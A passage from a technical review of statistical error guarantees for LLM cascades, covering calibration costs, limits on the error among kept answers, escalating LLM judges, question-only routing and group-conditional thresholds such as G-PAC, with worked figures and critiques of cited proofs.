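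3. Fast answers to the 300 calibration problems, at about 3,620 tokens each, cost $0.46.
4. The audit needs expert answers to about 190 different problems, which cost $1.62.
5. Calibration therefore costs $2.08, and 2.08/0.00465 is about 450 problems.

If the deployed system really cost the recalculated $0.46, it would break even at about 330 problems. The same calculation for ZebraLogic gives about 690 puzzles, more than the 500 in the test set. This agrees with the paper's token counts, which are 7,530 per puzzle with calibration included and 7,340 for the reasoning model alone.

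With the exact binomial bound, the system needs more problems to break even. Expert answers to all 300 MATH-500 calibration problems bring the calibration cost to $3.02, and the higher expert-call rate of 40.9 percent reduces the saving on each later problem. The system breaks even after roughly 900 to 1,100 problems, depending on how much longer the expert's answers are for difficult problems.

A larger calibration set could still save money. With 1,000 problems, the exact bound permits 20 losses, and the expert-call rate would fall to about 15 percent. Calibration would cost about $10, but after roughly 3,000 problems the total cost would be lower than with 300 calibration problems. These sums are trivial for a commercial service, but they matter more when the expert is a person or when somebody has to write the answer key. The developer also has to pay for calibration again after every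 change of model.

The token savings omit another cost of stated confidence. To produce the score, the fast model has to read the question and its own answer ten times. If it reads the full solution each time, it uses about 36,000 input tokens per MATH-500 problem. At the listed input price of $0.11 per million tokens, that costs $0.0040, nearly the whole saving of $0.00465. Showing the model only the final answer would avoid most of this cost, as would a provider's discount for repeated input. Token probabilities come with the fast answer at no extra charge.

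### A reviewer with limited hours

A provider can usually run a reasoning model more often if the threshold requires it, but a human reviewer has a fixed number of hours, which then determine the threshold. The developer can set this threshold from the scores of unlabelled questions, because the expert-call rate doesn't depend on the expert's answers. The developer can then use the calibration set to find which error tolerance the reviewer's hours can support.

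Suppose a reviewer can handle 10 percent of the ZebraLogic puzzles and answers them as well as the reasoning model does. In the experiments above, that review rate corresponded to a tolerance of 10.5 percent, and lowering the tolerance to 4.3 percent required four times as many reviews. Even with a suitable threshold, the workload varies. If 1,000 questions arrive each day and 10 percent exceed the threshold on average, the reviewer will get between about 80 and 120 on most days. When the queue is too long, the system has to hold questions back, because the guarantee doesn't cover fast answers to questions above the threshold.

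How much a few expert reviews reduce errors depends on the model and the uncertainty score. Zellinger and Thomson used reasoning length as the score and assumed that the human is always right. Sending the 7.5 percent of problems with the longest reasoning to the human cut Qwen3-235B's error rate on the remaining problems from 3 percent to below 1 percent. DeepSeek R1's error rate fell from 6 to 3 percent, but only when 20 percent of the problems were deferred. Deferring by reasoning length did not improve results for OpenAI's o3.

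Confident mistakes are especially hard to find with scores taken from the model's output. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested rules for choosing which answers to financial questions to review. When 20 percent of the answers could be reviewed, rules based on the output caught 7 to 25 percent of the confident wrong answers. Random selection would catch 20 percent on average. Two probes of the models' internal states caught 26 to 40 percent.

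The most uncertain answers may also be the wrong ones to review first. In Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, the example is a reviewer who can correct a wrong number directly from the cited table but can't easily repair a claim whose scope is unclear. They rank answers by

$$\frac{\text{risk of error}\times\text{ease of correction}\times\text{impact}}{\text{cost of review}}.$$

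They compared this combined ranking with ranking by risk alone on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. With 144 reviews, both rankings caught almost as many wrong answers as possible, but the combined ranking caught about 102 with enough evidence to correct them, compared with about 43 for risk alone. It also caught more of these correctable answers at every review capacity from 5 to 40 percent.

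No human reviewers took part in this test. Park and colleagues assigned each type of error an ease of correction and used fixed rules to decide which errors counted as correctable. The combined ranking left every answer with a distorted scope unreviewed, and more of the severe errors remained overall.

A developer can combine such a ranking with the guarantee, since the theorem holds for any score fixed before calibration. The assumption that the loss is zero after review is harder to satisfy. If the reviewer can't correct a wrong answer and it still reaches the user, the calibration underestimates the system's loss. The developer should then withhold such answers or count the remaining errors in the loss.

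### Larger and newer models

The main cost figures come from small open models released in 2025, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The identity still applies to newer models, but the ratio r, the prices and the fast model's losses may all differ, so a developer has to measure them again for each pair.

In *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, Lazem and Teahan (2026) tested a system with a statistical guarantee on eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The expert is the full model, and the fast model is a copy that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The models accept or reject findings extracted from patients' records, and a disagreement between the two versions counts as an error. With a tolerance of 5 percent, applied separately to acceptances and rejections, the system sent between 1.1 and 20.2 percent of decisions to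 the full model.

Lazem and Teahan put the resulting computation at 25.8 to 40.2 percent of the full model's, or 26.7 to 48.4 percent under their strictest procedure. For each deferred decision, these figures include only the full model's computation, although the compressed model has already run. Including the compressed model's computation raises the first range to about 26 to 45 percent. They measure computation by the number of bits rather than by time, and using fewer bits can be slower. In their tests of 70-billion-parameter models, the 4-bit version processed about 5 prompts per second, while a version that kept 16-bit storage processed about 9.

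The savings are large here because the two versions rarely disagree. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result with three unrelated models of 3, 9 and 14 billion parameters. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, the certified system answered 83.3 percent of 300 test questions correctly at a relative cost of 1.29, while the 9-billion-parameter model alone reached 85.0 percent at a cost of 1.10. The guarantee required no deferral, because the permitted risk was 45 percent and even the smallest model erred on only 25.3 percent of questions. Developers would benefit from comparing any such system with a single mid-sized model before calibrating it.

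*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) uses pairs of small and large commercial models, from the GPT and Claude families, to grade students' work. The Claude pair cut the cost by 76 percent and the median latency by 61 percent compared with using the large model throughout. Its agreement score was 0.017 lower, with a 95 percent interval from 0.039 lower to 0.005 higher. The thresholds came from the same data as the results, so these savings carry no guarantee. Using a separate calibration set with an upper confidence bound would probably reduce the savings.

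## Bounding the error among the answers a model keeps

Most of the guarantees so far limit the average loss over all questions, and questions that go to the expert count as zero. A person who receives a fast answer may care more about the *accepted-answer error*, which is the error rate among the fast answers that the system kept. The two are related by

$$\text{average error} = \text{share of answers kept}\times\text{accepted-answer error}.$$

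If the average error across all questions is 3 percent, then 3.75 percent of the kept answers are wrong when the system keeps 80 percent of the fast answers, and 15 percent are wrong when it keeps 20 percent. In the *PAC Reasoning* experiments on MATH-500, the Qwen pair kept 78.5 percent of the fast answers and had a mean loss of 2.1 percent, or losses on about 2.7 percent of the kept answers. The Llama pair kept 31 percent, so its tolerance of 10 percent would have permitted losses on almost a third of the answers it kept.

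A limit on the accepted-answer error also limits the average error, since the share of answers kept is never more than one. For the same ε, it is the stricter guarantee and usually requires more expert calls. But a low accepted-answer error is weak evidence of a system's usefulness. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares a model that answers 5 percent of questions and gets 99 percent of them right with one that answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent right. The second might be just as accurate as the first if it answered only the 5 percent of questions where its confidence was highest.

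The average error suits a research group that wants to use a whole labelled dataset, because every item counts equally. A customer or patient who gets a single fast answer from the model gains nothing from the expert's work on other people's questions, so the accepted-answer error suits them better.

### The error can fall as the threshold rises

As in the earlier ten-question example, the error among accepted answers can fall as the threshold rises. It can also cross the limit several times. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the uncertainty scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model is wrong whenever the score is between 0.1 and 0.2 or above 0.6, and right otherwise.

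| Threshold | Answers kept | Average error | Accepted-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 10% | 16.7% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

With a limit of 20 percent, thresholds up to 0.125 and from 0.5 to 0.625 are safe, but those between 0.125 and 0.5 are unsafe.

Conformal risk control needs a loss that moves in one direction as the threshold changes, but the error rate among kept answers can rise or fall. *LEC* (2025) tried to avoid this problem by using a running total. Each kept answer adds 1−ε if it is wrong and subtracts ε if it is right, so the total is zero or less exactly when the error rate is at most ε. The rule picks the highest threshold at which the total over the calibration set is −1 or lower. However, Lin and Dong (2026) point out in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* that right and wrong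 answers move this loss in opposite directions, so the usual proof for small samples doesn't apply.

Wang and colleagues calculated what the *LEC* rule does in the example above, with 25 calibration questions and a limit of 20 percent. Averaged over all possible calibration sets, the accepted-answer error is 20.8 percent. The excess is small, but the theorem allows none. (Wang was also the first author of *LEC*.)

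The excess depends on how much a single calibration question can move the threshold. Angelopoulos (2026) proves a bound on the excess in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*. The bound grows with the expected shift in the threshold's rank when one question is removed. When the score ranks the answers well, one question barely moves the threshold, but in the four-band example it can move the threshold from the first safe region to the second.

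A high-probability guarantee avoids the problem, because the proof of the first-failure rule doesn't require the risk to rise. At a threshold fixed beforehand, the kept calibration answers are a random sample of the answers the system would keep in use. The number of errors among them follows a binomial distribution, so the exact binomial bound applies. A search that starts from the strictest threshold will usually stop in the second band, before reaching the safe region around 0.55. The guarantee still holds, but the system defers more than it has to.

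Only kept answers count here, so the sample is smaller than for the average error. With a limit of 10 percent and 95 percent confidence, a threshold must keep at least 29 calibration answers to pass, and if it keeps exactly 29, all of them must be correct. A search that starts at a threshold that keeps only five answers fails immediately. The developer can use unlabelled questions to find a starting threshold that keeps enough answers.

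Wang and colleagues also propose their own repair, which certifies one safe threshold on separate data and then extends it a limited distance. Its guarantee holds only on average over the final calibration sets, whereas the guarantee of *Learn then Test* holds with high probability for the threshold actually chosen. *Learn then Test* also kept more answers than the better of the repair's two versions in 51 of 60 comparisons, so there seems to be little reason to prefer the weaker guarantee here.

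*COIN* combines the first-failure search with either the exact binomial bound or Hoeffding's. On multiple-choice questions that test common sense, with an error limit of 15 percent, the exact version kept 85 percent of the correct answers given by Qwen2.5-14B, while an earlier method based on conformal p-values kept 49 percent. For Vicuna-13B, the Hoeffding version scored higher than the exact one, 92 percent against 79, probably because a run scores zero if its test error exceeds the limit, and the more cautious Hoeffding version exceeds it less often. The Hoeffding version can't have kept more answers, because Hoeffding's bound is never lower than the exact bound on the same data.

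### Judges that escalate or abstain

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies an accepted-answer guarantee to language models used as judges. Developers often ask a strong model which of two answers is better, because collecting human opinions is slow and expensive. Here, Mistral-7B, a small open model, judges each pair first. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if needed, to GPT-4-turbo. If none of them is confident enough, the system gives no verdict.

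The guarantee covers only the pairs that receive a verdict. For example, with 90 percent confidence over the random draw of calibration data, at least 85 percent of the verdicts will match the preference of most human annotators. The developer chooses both percentages.

Calibration uses about 500 pairs with human labels. A first-failure search with the exact binomial bound sets the first judge's threshold. The next judge is calibrated on the pairs the first one deferred. Each of the three judges gets a third of the permitted 10 percent chance of failure. The combined disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it can't exceed 15 percent if each judge disagrees with people on at most 15 percent of the pairs it keeps.

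The published proof has two gaps. First, it takes a bound that is valid at each fixed threshold and applies it to a threshold chosen from the data. The first-failure argument closes this gap if the list of thresholds is fixed beforehand. Second, the proof treats the first judge's threshold as fixed when it calibrates the second judge, although both thresholds are chosen using the same pairs. Using separate calibration pairs for each judge would close this gap but require more human labels.

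#### Simulated annotators

The confidence score comes from simulating five human annotators. The researchers show the judge five example verdicts from one annotator and record the probability it gives to each answer. They repeat this with examples from each of the other four and average the probabilities. If the simulated annotators disagree, the confidence is low.

This brought GPT-4-turbo's confidence closer to how often it agreed with people. On AlpacaEval, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, the average gap between the two fell from 0.217 with ordinary token probabilities to 0.095. But the gap also fell to 0.113 when the example verdicts were replaced with random ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from prompting the model several times with examples, and little came from what the examples revealed about human preferences.

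#### Coverage and cost

Jung and colleagues tested the system on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR), on real conversations with chatbots (ChatArena) and on a smaller benchmark for judges (Auto-J). Each result is an average over 1,000 random splits.

| Dataset | Target agreement | Pairs given a verdict | Runs that met the target | Verdicts from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 43.5% |
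| ChatArena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 17.5% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 28.9% |

Without abstaining, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78 percent of the ChatArena pairs and 63 percent of the Auto-J pairs, too few to meet these targets. When the researchers set GPT-4's threshold with no margin for chance, it judged 60.9 percent of the ChatArena pairs but met the target in only 54 percent of runs.

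The success rates are hard to reconcile with the average agreement. In one ChatArena experiment with a target of 80 percent, the mean agreement was 80.2 percent, but 90.5 percent of runs met the target. If the results roughly follow a bell curve, this would require a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points. But calibration on the roughly 390 pairs the system keeps has a sampling error of about 2 points, and the exact bound should leave a margin of at least 2.5 points, so we would expect a mean agreement of 82 or 83 percent.

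The savings depend on how many times the GPT-4 baseline is prompted. With five simulated annotators, the ChatArena system in the table cost 43 percent less than GPT-4 prompted five times per pair, but 2.8 times as much as GPT-4 prompted once. With a single prompt per judge, it cost 34 percent less than one GPT-4 call per pair and judged 60.9 percent of the pairs. Using five annotators instead of one raised coverage by only 2.3 percentage points. At the lower target of 80 percent, the single-prompt system judged 77.6 percent of the pairs at 21.5 percent of GPT-4's cost, and a version without GPT-4 judged 68.3 percent at 12.6 percent of GPT-4's cost. These costs include only payments to OpenAI, so the open models count as free.

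The system tends to abstain where people disagree. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human opinions on each of 600 ChatArena pairs. On average, 90 percent of annotators sided with the majority on pairs the system judged, compared with 82 percent on pairs where it abstained. This is sensible behaviour for a judge, but a ranking of chatbots by their share of wins would leave out many of the close contests, and the guarantee doesn't cover the win rate over all pairs.

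### Small models that state their confidence in words

Shen also tested whether the eleven small models' stated confidence is good enough to certify a limit on the error among accepted answers. The questions come from ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), and the models defer to a human when their confidence is too low. Shen measured errors against the answer key.

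Shen shows a limit of *temperature scaling*, a common way to correct overconfidence. It divides the log-odds of every confidence by the same constant, which can pull a confidence of 0.9 towards 0.5 but never below it. If a model's confidence is always above 0.5 and it is right less than half the time, no constant can make its confidence match its accuracy. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, got 22.4 percent of the TruthfulQA questions right, so the gap between its confidence and accuracy after scaling must be at least 0.276. The measured gap was 0.283. Eight of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark came within about a percentage point of the minimum gap.

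*Platt scaling* can also shift the log-odds up or down, and it works much better. For Gemma3-1B on ARC, it reduced the gap from 0.687 to 0.030. But like any increasing rescaling, it doesn't improve the choice of answers to keep. If a model is right a quarter of the time and its rescaled confidence is about 25 percent on every answer, that confidence is accurate but too low to justify keeping any of them.

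Shen's certificate uses 200 calibration questions and the exact binomial bound, with the permitted 5 percent chance of failure divided among all the distinct confidence values. With a limit of 20 percent on the accepted-answer error, only three of the 22 combinations received a usable threshold:

| Model and benchmark | Answers kept | Error among kept answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
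| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

With a limit of 10 percent, none did. Shen regards these refusals as informative, since they return the decision to a human. But some of them result more from the size of the calibration set than from the model. Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on only 8.2 percent of the ARC test questions, so it would meet a 10 percent limit without deferring. With about 20 candidate thresholds, roughly the average in the study, the procedure certifies keeping every answer only if the model makes at most 8 errors in 200, and we would expect it to make 16.

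Dividing the chance of failure also matters at the 20 percent limit. Gemma3-12B was wrong on 10.8 percent of the ARC test questions but received no certificate. If a fixed sequence tested the option of keeping every answer first, that option would pass with up to 30 errors in 200, and a model this accurate would make more than 30 in only about 2 percent of calibration sets. The divided bound allows only about 24 errors, which such a model would exceed about a quarter of the time. Stated confidences are whole numbers from 0 to 100, so an order is easy to fix in advance. No order would help the weaker models much, because they make too many errors and their confidence hardly separates right answers from wrong ones.

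In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose the first option would have had a perfect score and easily earned a certificate. Shen shuffled the options before running any model, which reduced this strategy's accuracy to 24.8 percent.

### Dividing an error budget among several models

When several models in a cascade each keep some answers, the developer may want to know which of them causes the errors. Sun and colleagues divide one error budget among the stages. Their "accepted-error risk" counts the wrong answers a stage accepts as a share of *all* questions, so it is a form of average error. If a stage keeps 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong, 20 percent of its accepted answers are wrong, but it uses only 2 percentage points of the budget.

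With this definition the stages simply add up, because each question is accepted at most once:

$$\text{total risk}=\sum_{k}\mathbb{P}(\text{stage } k \text{ accepts the question and is wrong})\;\le\;\sum_k \varepsilon_k=\varepsilon.$$

Accepted-answer errors can't be added in this way, since each has a different divisor.

The developer can weight the shares ε_k by each model's cost, error rate and the number of questions that reach it. The developer uses one dataset to build candidate cascades and another to choose the cheapest for its accuracy, then checks each stage on its own fresh questions. A stage passes if (errors + 1)/(questions + 1) is at most ε_k. This is the same correction as in conformal risk control, and the guarantee likewise holds on average over calibration sets. If any stage fails, a fallback replaces the whole cascade.

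With a total budget of 45 percent on MMLU, the chosen split gave 26.3 points to the smallest model, 13.2 to the middle one and 5.5 to the largest, and all three passed. The smallest total budgets that passed were very loose for models of this kind, at 35 percent on MMLU, 30 percent on GSM8K and 40 percent on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

Separate budgets can also reject a cascade whose total risk is within budget. On GSM8K with a budget of 25 percent, the three corrected risks added up to only 18.2 percent, but the largest model's was 3.12 percent, above its share of 3.07 percent. With one fewer error on its 384 check questions, it would have passed.

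Giving more of the budget to cheap models saves money but lowers accuracy. Compared with equal shares, the cost-weighted split reduced the cost on HellaSwag by a third and accuracy from 66.3 to 65.0 percent. On GSM8K, it reduced the cost by 13 percent and accuracy from 78.3 to 75.3 percent. As on MMLU, the middle model alone was cheaper and more accurate than the cost-weighted cascade on both benchmarks, and it got 86.7 percent right on GSM8K. The smallest model solves only 55 percent of GSM8K problems, and a budget of 45 percent lets it keep far too many of its answers.

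The definition also counts no error when every stage rejects a question, even though the system then returns the most confident of the answers it already has. A cascade that rejected everything would have zero risk even if every answer it returned was wrong. In the reported tests, this fallback was used for only three of 300 questions on GSM8K and none on the other two benchmarks. The MMLU figures are also inconsistent. The stages' errors add up to about 40 percent of all the check questions, but the cascade was wrong on only 16.7 percent of the test questions. Samples of around 300 from one distribution would almost never differ by that much, so the two sets of questions were probably not equally difficult.

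Even a strict limit on the first model's error rate doesn't cover the questions it passes on. Wang and colleagues combined Qwen2.5-7B with the larger Qwen2.5-32B on common-sense questions. The small model kept 67 percent of the questions and got 8.0 percent of those wrong, well within the limit of 20 percent. The whole system got 16.1 percent of all questions wrong. The larger model therefore got about a third of its questions wrong, which isn't surprising because it received the hard ones.

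### Choosing the model before it answers

All of these systems run the cheap model first and check its answer or confidence. *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) instead uses a gate that takes only the question as input, which avoids the cost of generating answers that are then discarded. The gate, a simple classifier trained on a numerical summary of the text, estimates whether the cheap model, Mixtral-8x7B, is safe to use instead of GPT-4, which costs 24.5 times as much per question.

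The guarantee limits the expert-relative loss among the questions sent to Mixtral, at 90 percent confidence.

| | GSM8K, limit 30% | MMLU, limit 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to the cheap model | 36.7% | 90.3% |
| Losses among those | 28.0% | 19.1% |
| Losses among all questions | 10.3% | 17.2% |
| Cost saved | 35% | 87% |

The third row, which follows from the identity at the start of this section, shows that comparing the two limits directly is misleading. GSM8K has the looser limit, but its users lose fewer correct answers overall because most questions still go to GPT-4.

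The 87 percent saving on MMLU is less impressive than it looks, because losses would be only 21.6 percent if every question went to Mixtral, 1.6 percentage points above the 20 percent limit. On GSM8K, sending every question to Mixtral would give losses of 35.4 percent, and the gate reduces this to 28.0 percent among the questions it selects. A threshold tuned on validation data without a margin sent 59.6 percent of the GSM8K questions to Mixtral, with losses of 31.7 percent, just over the limit for that dataset.

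Uddin and Bauer give a useful test of whether a limit is achievable at all. Let π be the share of questions that are safe for the cheap model. Some threshold can meet the limit ε only if it satisfies

$$\frac{\text{share of safe questions sent to the cheap model}}{\text{share of unsafe questions sent to it}}\;\ge\;\frac{(1-\pi)(1-\varepsilon)}{\pi\,\varepsilon}.$$

For GSM8K, π is 0.646 and the required ratio at a limit of 30 percent is 1.28, which even a weak gate can reach for some questions. At a limit of 5 percent, the required ratio rises to 10.4. The gate scores only 0.58 at separating safe questions from unsafe ones, where 0.5 is chance, so it probably can't meet a limit that most users would consider strict. A gate that takes only the question as input cannot detect errors in the cheap model's answer.

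The threshold search has the same weakness as the older version of *PAC Reasoning*: it can skip a threshold that fails the bound. Uddin and Bauer defend this by showing that the observed loss rate moves in the right direction in over 99 percent of steps. That doesn't rule out extra false passes among the roughly 1,100 candidate thresholds from the GSM8K calibration set. Because the candidates overlap heavily, the true chance of failure may be only somewhat above 10 percent, but one random split per benchmark isn't enough to measure it. Uddin and Bauer note that *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) discusses a search that starts from the strictest threshold and doesn't assume the loss rate moves in the right direction.

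## Guarantees for each group of questions: G-PAC

A limit on the average loss can hide a high loss on one subject. Suppose a tutoring service gets 80 percent of its questions in algebra and 20 percent in geometry, and the tolerance is 3 percent. If it keeps every fast answer, it loses 1 percent of the correct expert answers in algebra and 10 percent in geometry. The average is

$$0.8\times 1\% + 0.2\times 10\% = 2.8\%.$$

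The system's overall loss is within the tolerance, but the loss for geometry students is more than three times the tolerance. In general, a group that makes up a share p of all questions can have a loss of up to ε/p, which is 60 percent for a group with 5 percent of the questions.

### Why the guarantee can't cover every single question

The strictest remedy would be to limit the loss on each question separately. *A note on the impossibility of conditional PAC-efficient reasoning* (Zeng, 2025) considers a system whose loss on almost any given question exceeds ε for at most a share α of calibration sets. It follows that, with α at 5 percent, if the fast answer to a question has a loss above ε, the system must call the expert on that question for at least 95 percent of calibration sets.

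The system would also have to defer the questions that the fast model gets right, though the reason is less obvious. Suppose there is a second world in which the expert beats the fast model on one such question and on a few very similar ones. If these make up one in 300,000 of all questions, a calibration set of 300 has at most a 0.1 percent chance of containing any of them. If it contains none, the calibration data are the same in both worlds, and so is the threshold. In the second world, the system may keep the fast answer for at most 5 percent of calibration sets, so in the first world it can keep that answer for at most 5.1 percent. A smaller set of similar questions brings this limit as close to 5 percent as we like.

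The argument fails for a help desk that gets the same question every day, because the calibration set will contain that question. The argument also requires a guarantee that covers every possible expert, because the expert's answers differ between the two worlds. Zeng's original result applied to almost every question. The current text limits it to questions on which the fast model exceeds the target loss, the part that follows from the definition.

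Conformal prediction has the same problem. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) credits Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, with proving that intervals valid at every point must have infinite expected length unless the distribution is discrete. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a version in which the method must include each possible answer with probability at least 1−α.

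Groups fixed in advance avoid the difficulty, because a calibration set can contain many questions from the same group.

### A threshold for each known group

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models*, introduce G-PAC, which sorts the calibration questions by group and calibrates a separate threshold û_j for each. A new question then uses the threshold of its own group. If R_j is the expected loss on a new question from group j, the guarantee is

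$$\mathbb{P}\big(R_j(\hat u_j)\le\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\alpha\quad\text{for each group } j.$$

The calibration questions within a group are independent draws from that group, so the earlier theorem applies to each group separately. G-PAC as published picks the highest threshold whose bound passes, but its proof, like that of the older version of *PAC Reasoning*, requires a search that stops at the first threshold whose bound fails.

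Separate thresholds can raise or lower the number of expert calls. In the tutoring example, the geometry loss has to fall from 10 to 3 percent. If the uncertainty score is unrelated to whether a geometry answer is good, the system must defer 70 percent of geometry questions, or 14 percent of all questions, whereas it deferred none with a single threshold.

The opposite happens when the same score means different things in different groups. In the earlier example of short and long texts with identical scores, separate thresholds would let the system keep all the short texts without correcting the scores first.

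Huang and colleagues state that the optimal grouping never needs more expert calls than a single threshold. This is true in principle, because the optimal grouping could give every group the same mix of questions, which would make their thresholds equal. But in their proof, they assume that the single threshold is safe in every group, although they had just noted that it may not be. The result therefore doesn't cover groups chosen for their meaning, such as school subjects.

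### Groups found from the scores

When no groups are given, a variant called C-PAC forms them by clustering the uncertainty scores. The experiments used three clusters. The developer can find the clusters on one part of the data and calibrate on the rest, which preserves the guarantee for each cluster. Using the same questions for both steps gives each step more data but weakens the guarantee.

The proof for known groups assumes that the calibration questions in a group are a fresh sample from it. If those questions also determined the group's boundaries, a different sample would have produced a different group, and the bound no longer strictly applies. The problem would be serious if the clustering used the losses, because it could then group together questions that had low losses by chance. C-PAC clusters only the scores, so the effect is probably small.

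The theorem allows for it with an extra error term:

$$R_j \le \varepsilon + c\,\delta,$$

where δ is the share of questions that the learned grouping puts in a different group from the optimal one. For a loss between 0 and 1 and k groups of similar size, the proof gives c = 2k. With three groups, a δ of just 1 percent adds 6 percentage points, which would more than double a tolerance of 5 percent. Nobody can measure δ either, because the optimal grouping is unknown. A developer who needs a definite limit should split the data.

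C-PAC also doesn't bound the loss for each subject. Geometry questions may be spread over all three clusters, and their losses can be high even if the loss over each cluster as a whole stays within ε.

### Results on three benchmarks

Huang and colleagues tested G-PAC with the same pair of Qwen models as *PAC Reasoning*, using the binary loss, α = 0.05 and 100 random splits. The groups are subjects in MATH-500, puzzle sizes in ZebraLogic, and scientific fields in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The calibration sets have 300, 500 and 224 questions, respectively.

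To measure the *group error gap*, the researchers average each group's test loss over the 100 runs and add up any amounts by which these averages exceed ε. The table gives results for the token-probability score, with the single threshold first and G-PAC second.

| Benchmark | ε | Mean loss | Group error gap | Tokens saved | Change in expert calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 5% | 3.1%, 2.8% | 1.0, 0 points | 56.9%, 43.4% | +13 points |
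| ZebraLogic | 8% | 6.0%, 4.2% | 10.3, 0 points | 27.7%, 10.9% | +17 points |
| GPQA | 15% | 11.2%, 11.6% | 0.3, 0 points | 8.7%, 13.8% | −5 points |

The paper reports token savings but not expert calls. The last column follows from the earlier identity relating token savings to expert calls, since both methods use the same models and so have the same overhead.

The largest gap is on ZebraLogic, where the biggest puzzles had the highest losses under a single threshold. If they were the only group above the tolerance, their mean loss was about 18 percent. Removing the excess loss eliminated more than half of the token savings. Across the three benchmarks and three uncertainty scores, G-PAC saved fewer tokens than the single threshold in six of nine comparisons.

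C-PAC also had a group error gap of zero in every test, measured over its own clusters. It saved more tokens than a single threshold on Arena-Hard when the score came from a router that reads only the question. With separate data for clustering and a tolerance of 10 percent, savings rose from 33 to 42 percent at almost the same mean loss. This is probably because a single threshold can't get past a range of scores with high losses, whereas C-PAC sets a new threshold in the next cluster. When the score ranks questions well, separate thresholds are wasteful, because the system defers the least trusted answers in one cluster and then keeps even less trusted ones in the next.

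A group error gap of zero doesn't show that the guarantee holds, because the gap uses each group's average loss across runs. Suppose the tolerance ε is 5 percent, and a subject's loss is 2 percent in half of the runs and 7 percent in the other half. Its average loss is 4.5 percent, so it adds nothing to the gap, although its loss exceeds ε in half of the runs. Huang and colleagues say a zero gap means that no group exceeds ε in any run, but their formula doesn't imply this.

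### The chance that at least one group fails

The G-PAC guarantee covers one group at a time. Huang and colleagues don't correct for the number of groups because they don't require all groups to be safe at once. But a service that promises a limit for every subject needs all groups to be safe at once.

With five groups and α = 0.05, each group may fail with a probability of 5 percent. The groups use separate calibration questions, so their failures are independent, and the chance of at least one failure can reach

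$$1-0.95^5\approx 22.6\%.$$

Without assuming independence, the upper limit is the sum of the five probabilities, 25 percent. For the seven subjects of MATH-500, the figure is 30 percent if we assume independence.

Dividing α by the number of groups fixes this. Each of the five groups then has a 1 percent chance of failure, so the chance that at least one fails can't exceed 5 percent. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* uses the same division for its group guarantees. The smaller α widens the margin in each group, so more questions go to the expert. For the bell-curve bound, z rises from 1.645 to 2.326, which widens the margin by 41 percent.

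Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) measured this tradeoff in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, using a system that abstains when uncertain and a 10 percent limit on the error rate among accepted answers. On the school science questions of ARC-Challenge, dividing α among five overlapping groups reduced the share of questions that Qwen3-4B answered from 58.4 to 47.8 percent. The system did not exceed the limit in any of 500 trials with or without this correction, so the correction had no visible safety benefit there. On MMLU-Pro, which has many more groups, removing the correction raised the share of trials over the limit from 0.6 to 14.0 percent. The system answered less than 2 percent of the questions in that test, so the result supports the theory but is less useful for choosing a setting.

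### Small groups

Splitting the calibration set can be a greater limitation than dividing α. With a binary loss, a tolerance of 5 percent and 95 percent confidence, the exact binomial bound requires at least 59 calibration questions in a group, even if no losses occur. The seven subjects of MATH-500 share 300 calibration questions, or about 43 each. At most five subjects could have 59, so the expert would have to answer every question in at least two subjects. If the developer also divides α by seven, each subject needs 97 calibration questions, and at most three could have that many.

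The experiments avoid this outcome because they use the bell-curve bound, which is zero whenever the audit finds no loss. In a group of 43 questions with a true loss rate of 5 percent, an audit that uses a fair coin and 86 draws finds no loss about a quarter of the time. A threshold with a loss rate just above the tolerance can therefore pass in about 25 percent of calibrations instead of the promised 5 percent.

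Conformal risk control needs less data because it bounds the error only on average over calibration sets. In *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, Aldirawi and Guo (2026) show that it still sends all of a group's questions to the fallback if the group has fewer than 1/ε − 1 calibration questions, which is 19 when the tolerance ε is 5 percent. They also prove that, if thresholds can take any value in an interval, the same is true of every deterministic rule that ignores the order of the questions, uses only that group's data and is valid for all distributions.

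The developer can merge small groups, but the guarantee then covers only the merged group. Salem and colleagues automate this with a hierarchy that lets a question from an uncertified group use the threshold of a broader one. They include only groups with at least 30 calibration questions. But with α divided by five, a group needs at least 44 answers to pass at their 10 percent limit, even if none are wrong, so some of the groups they include are too small to be certified.

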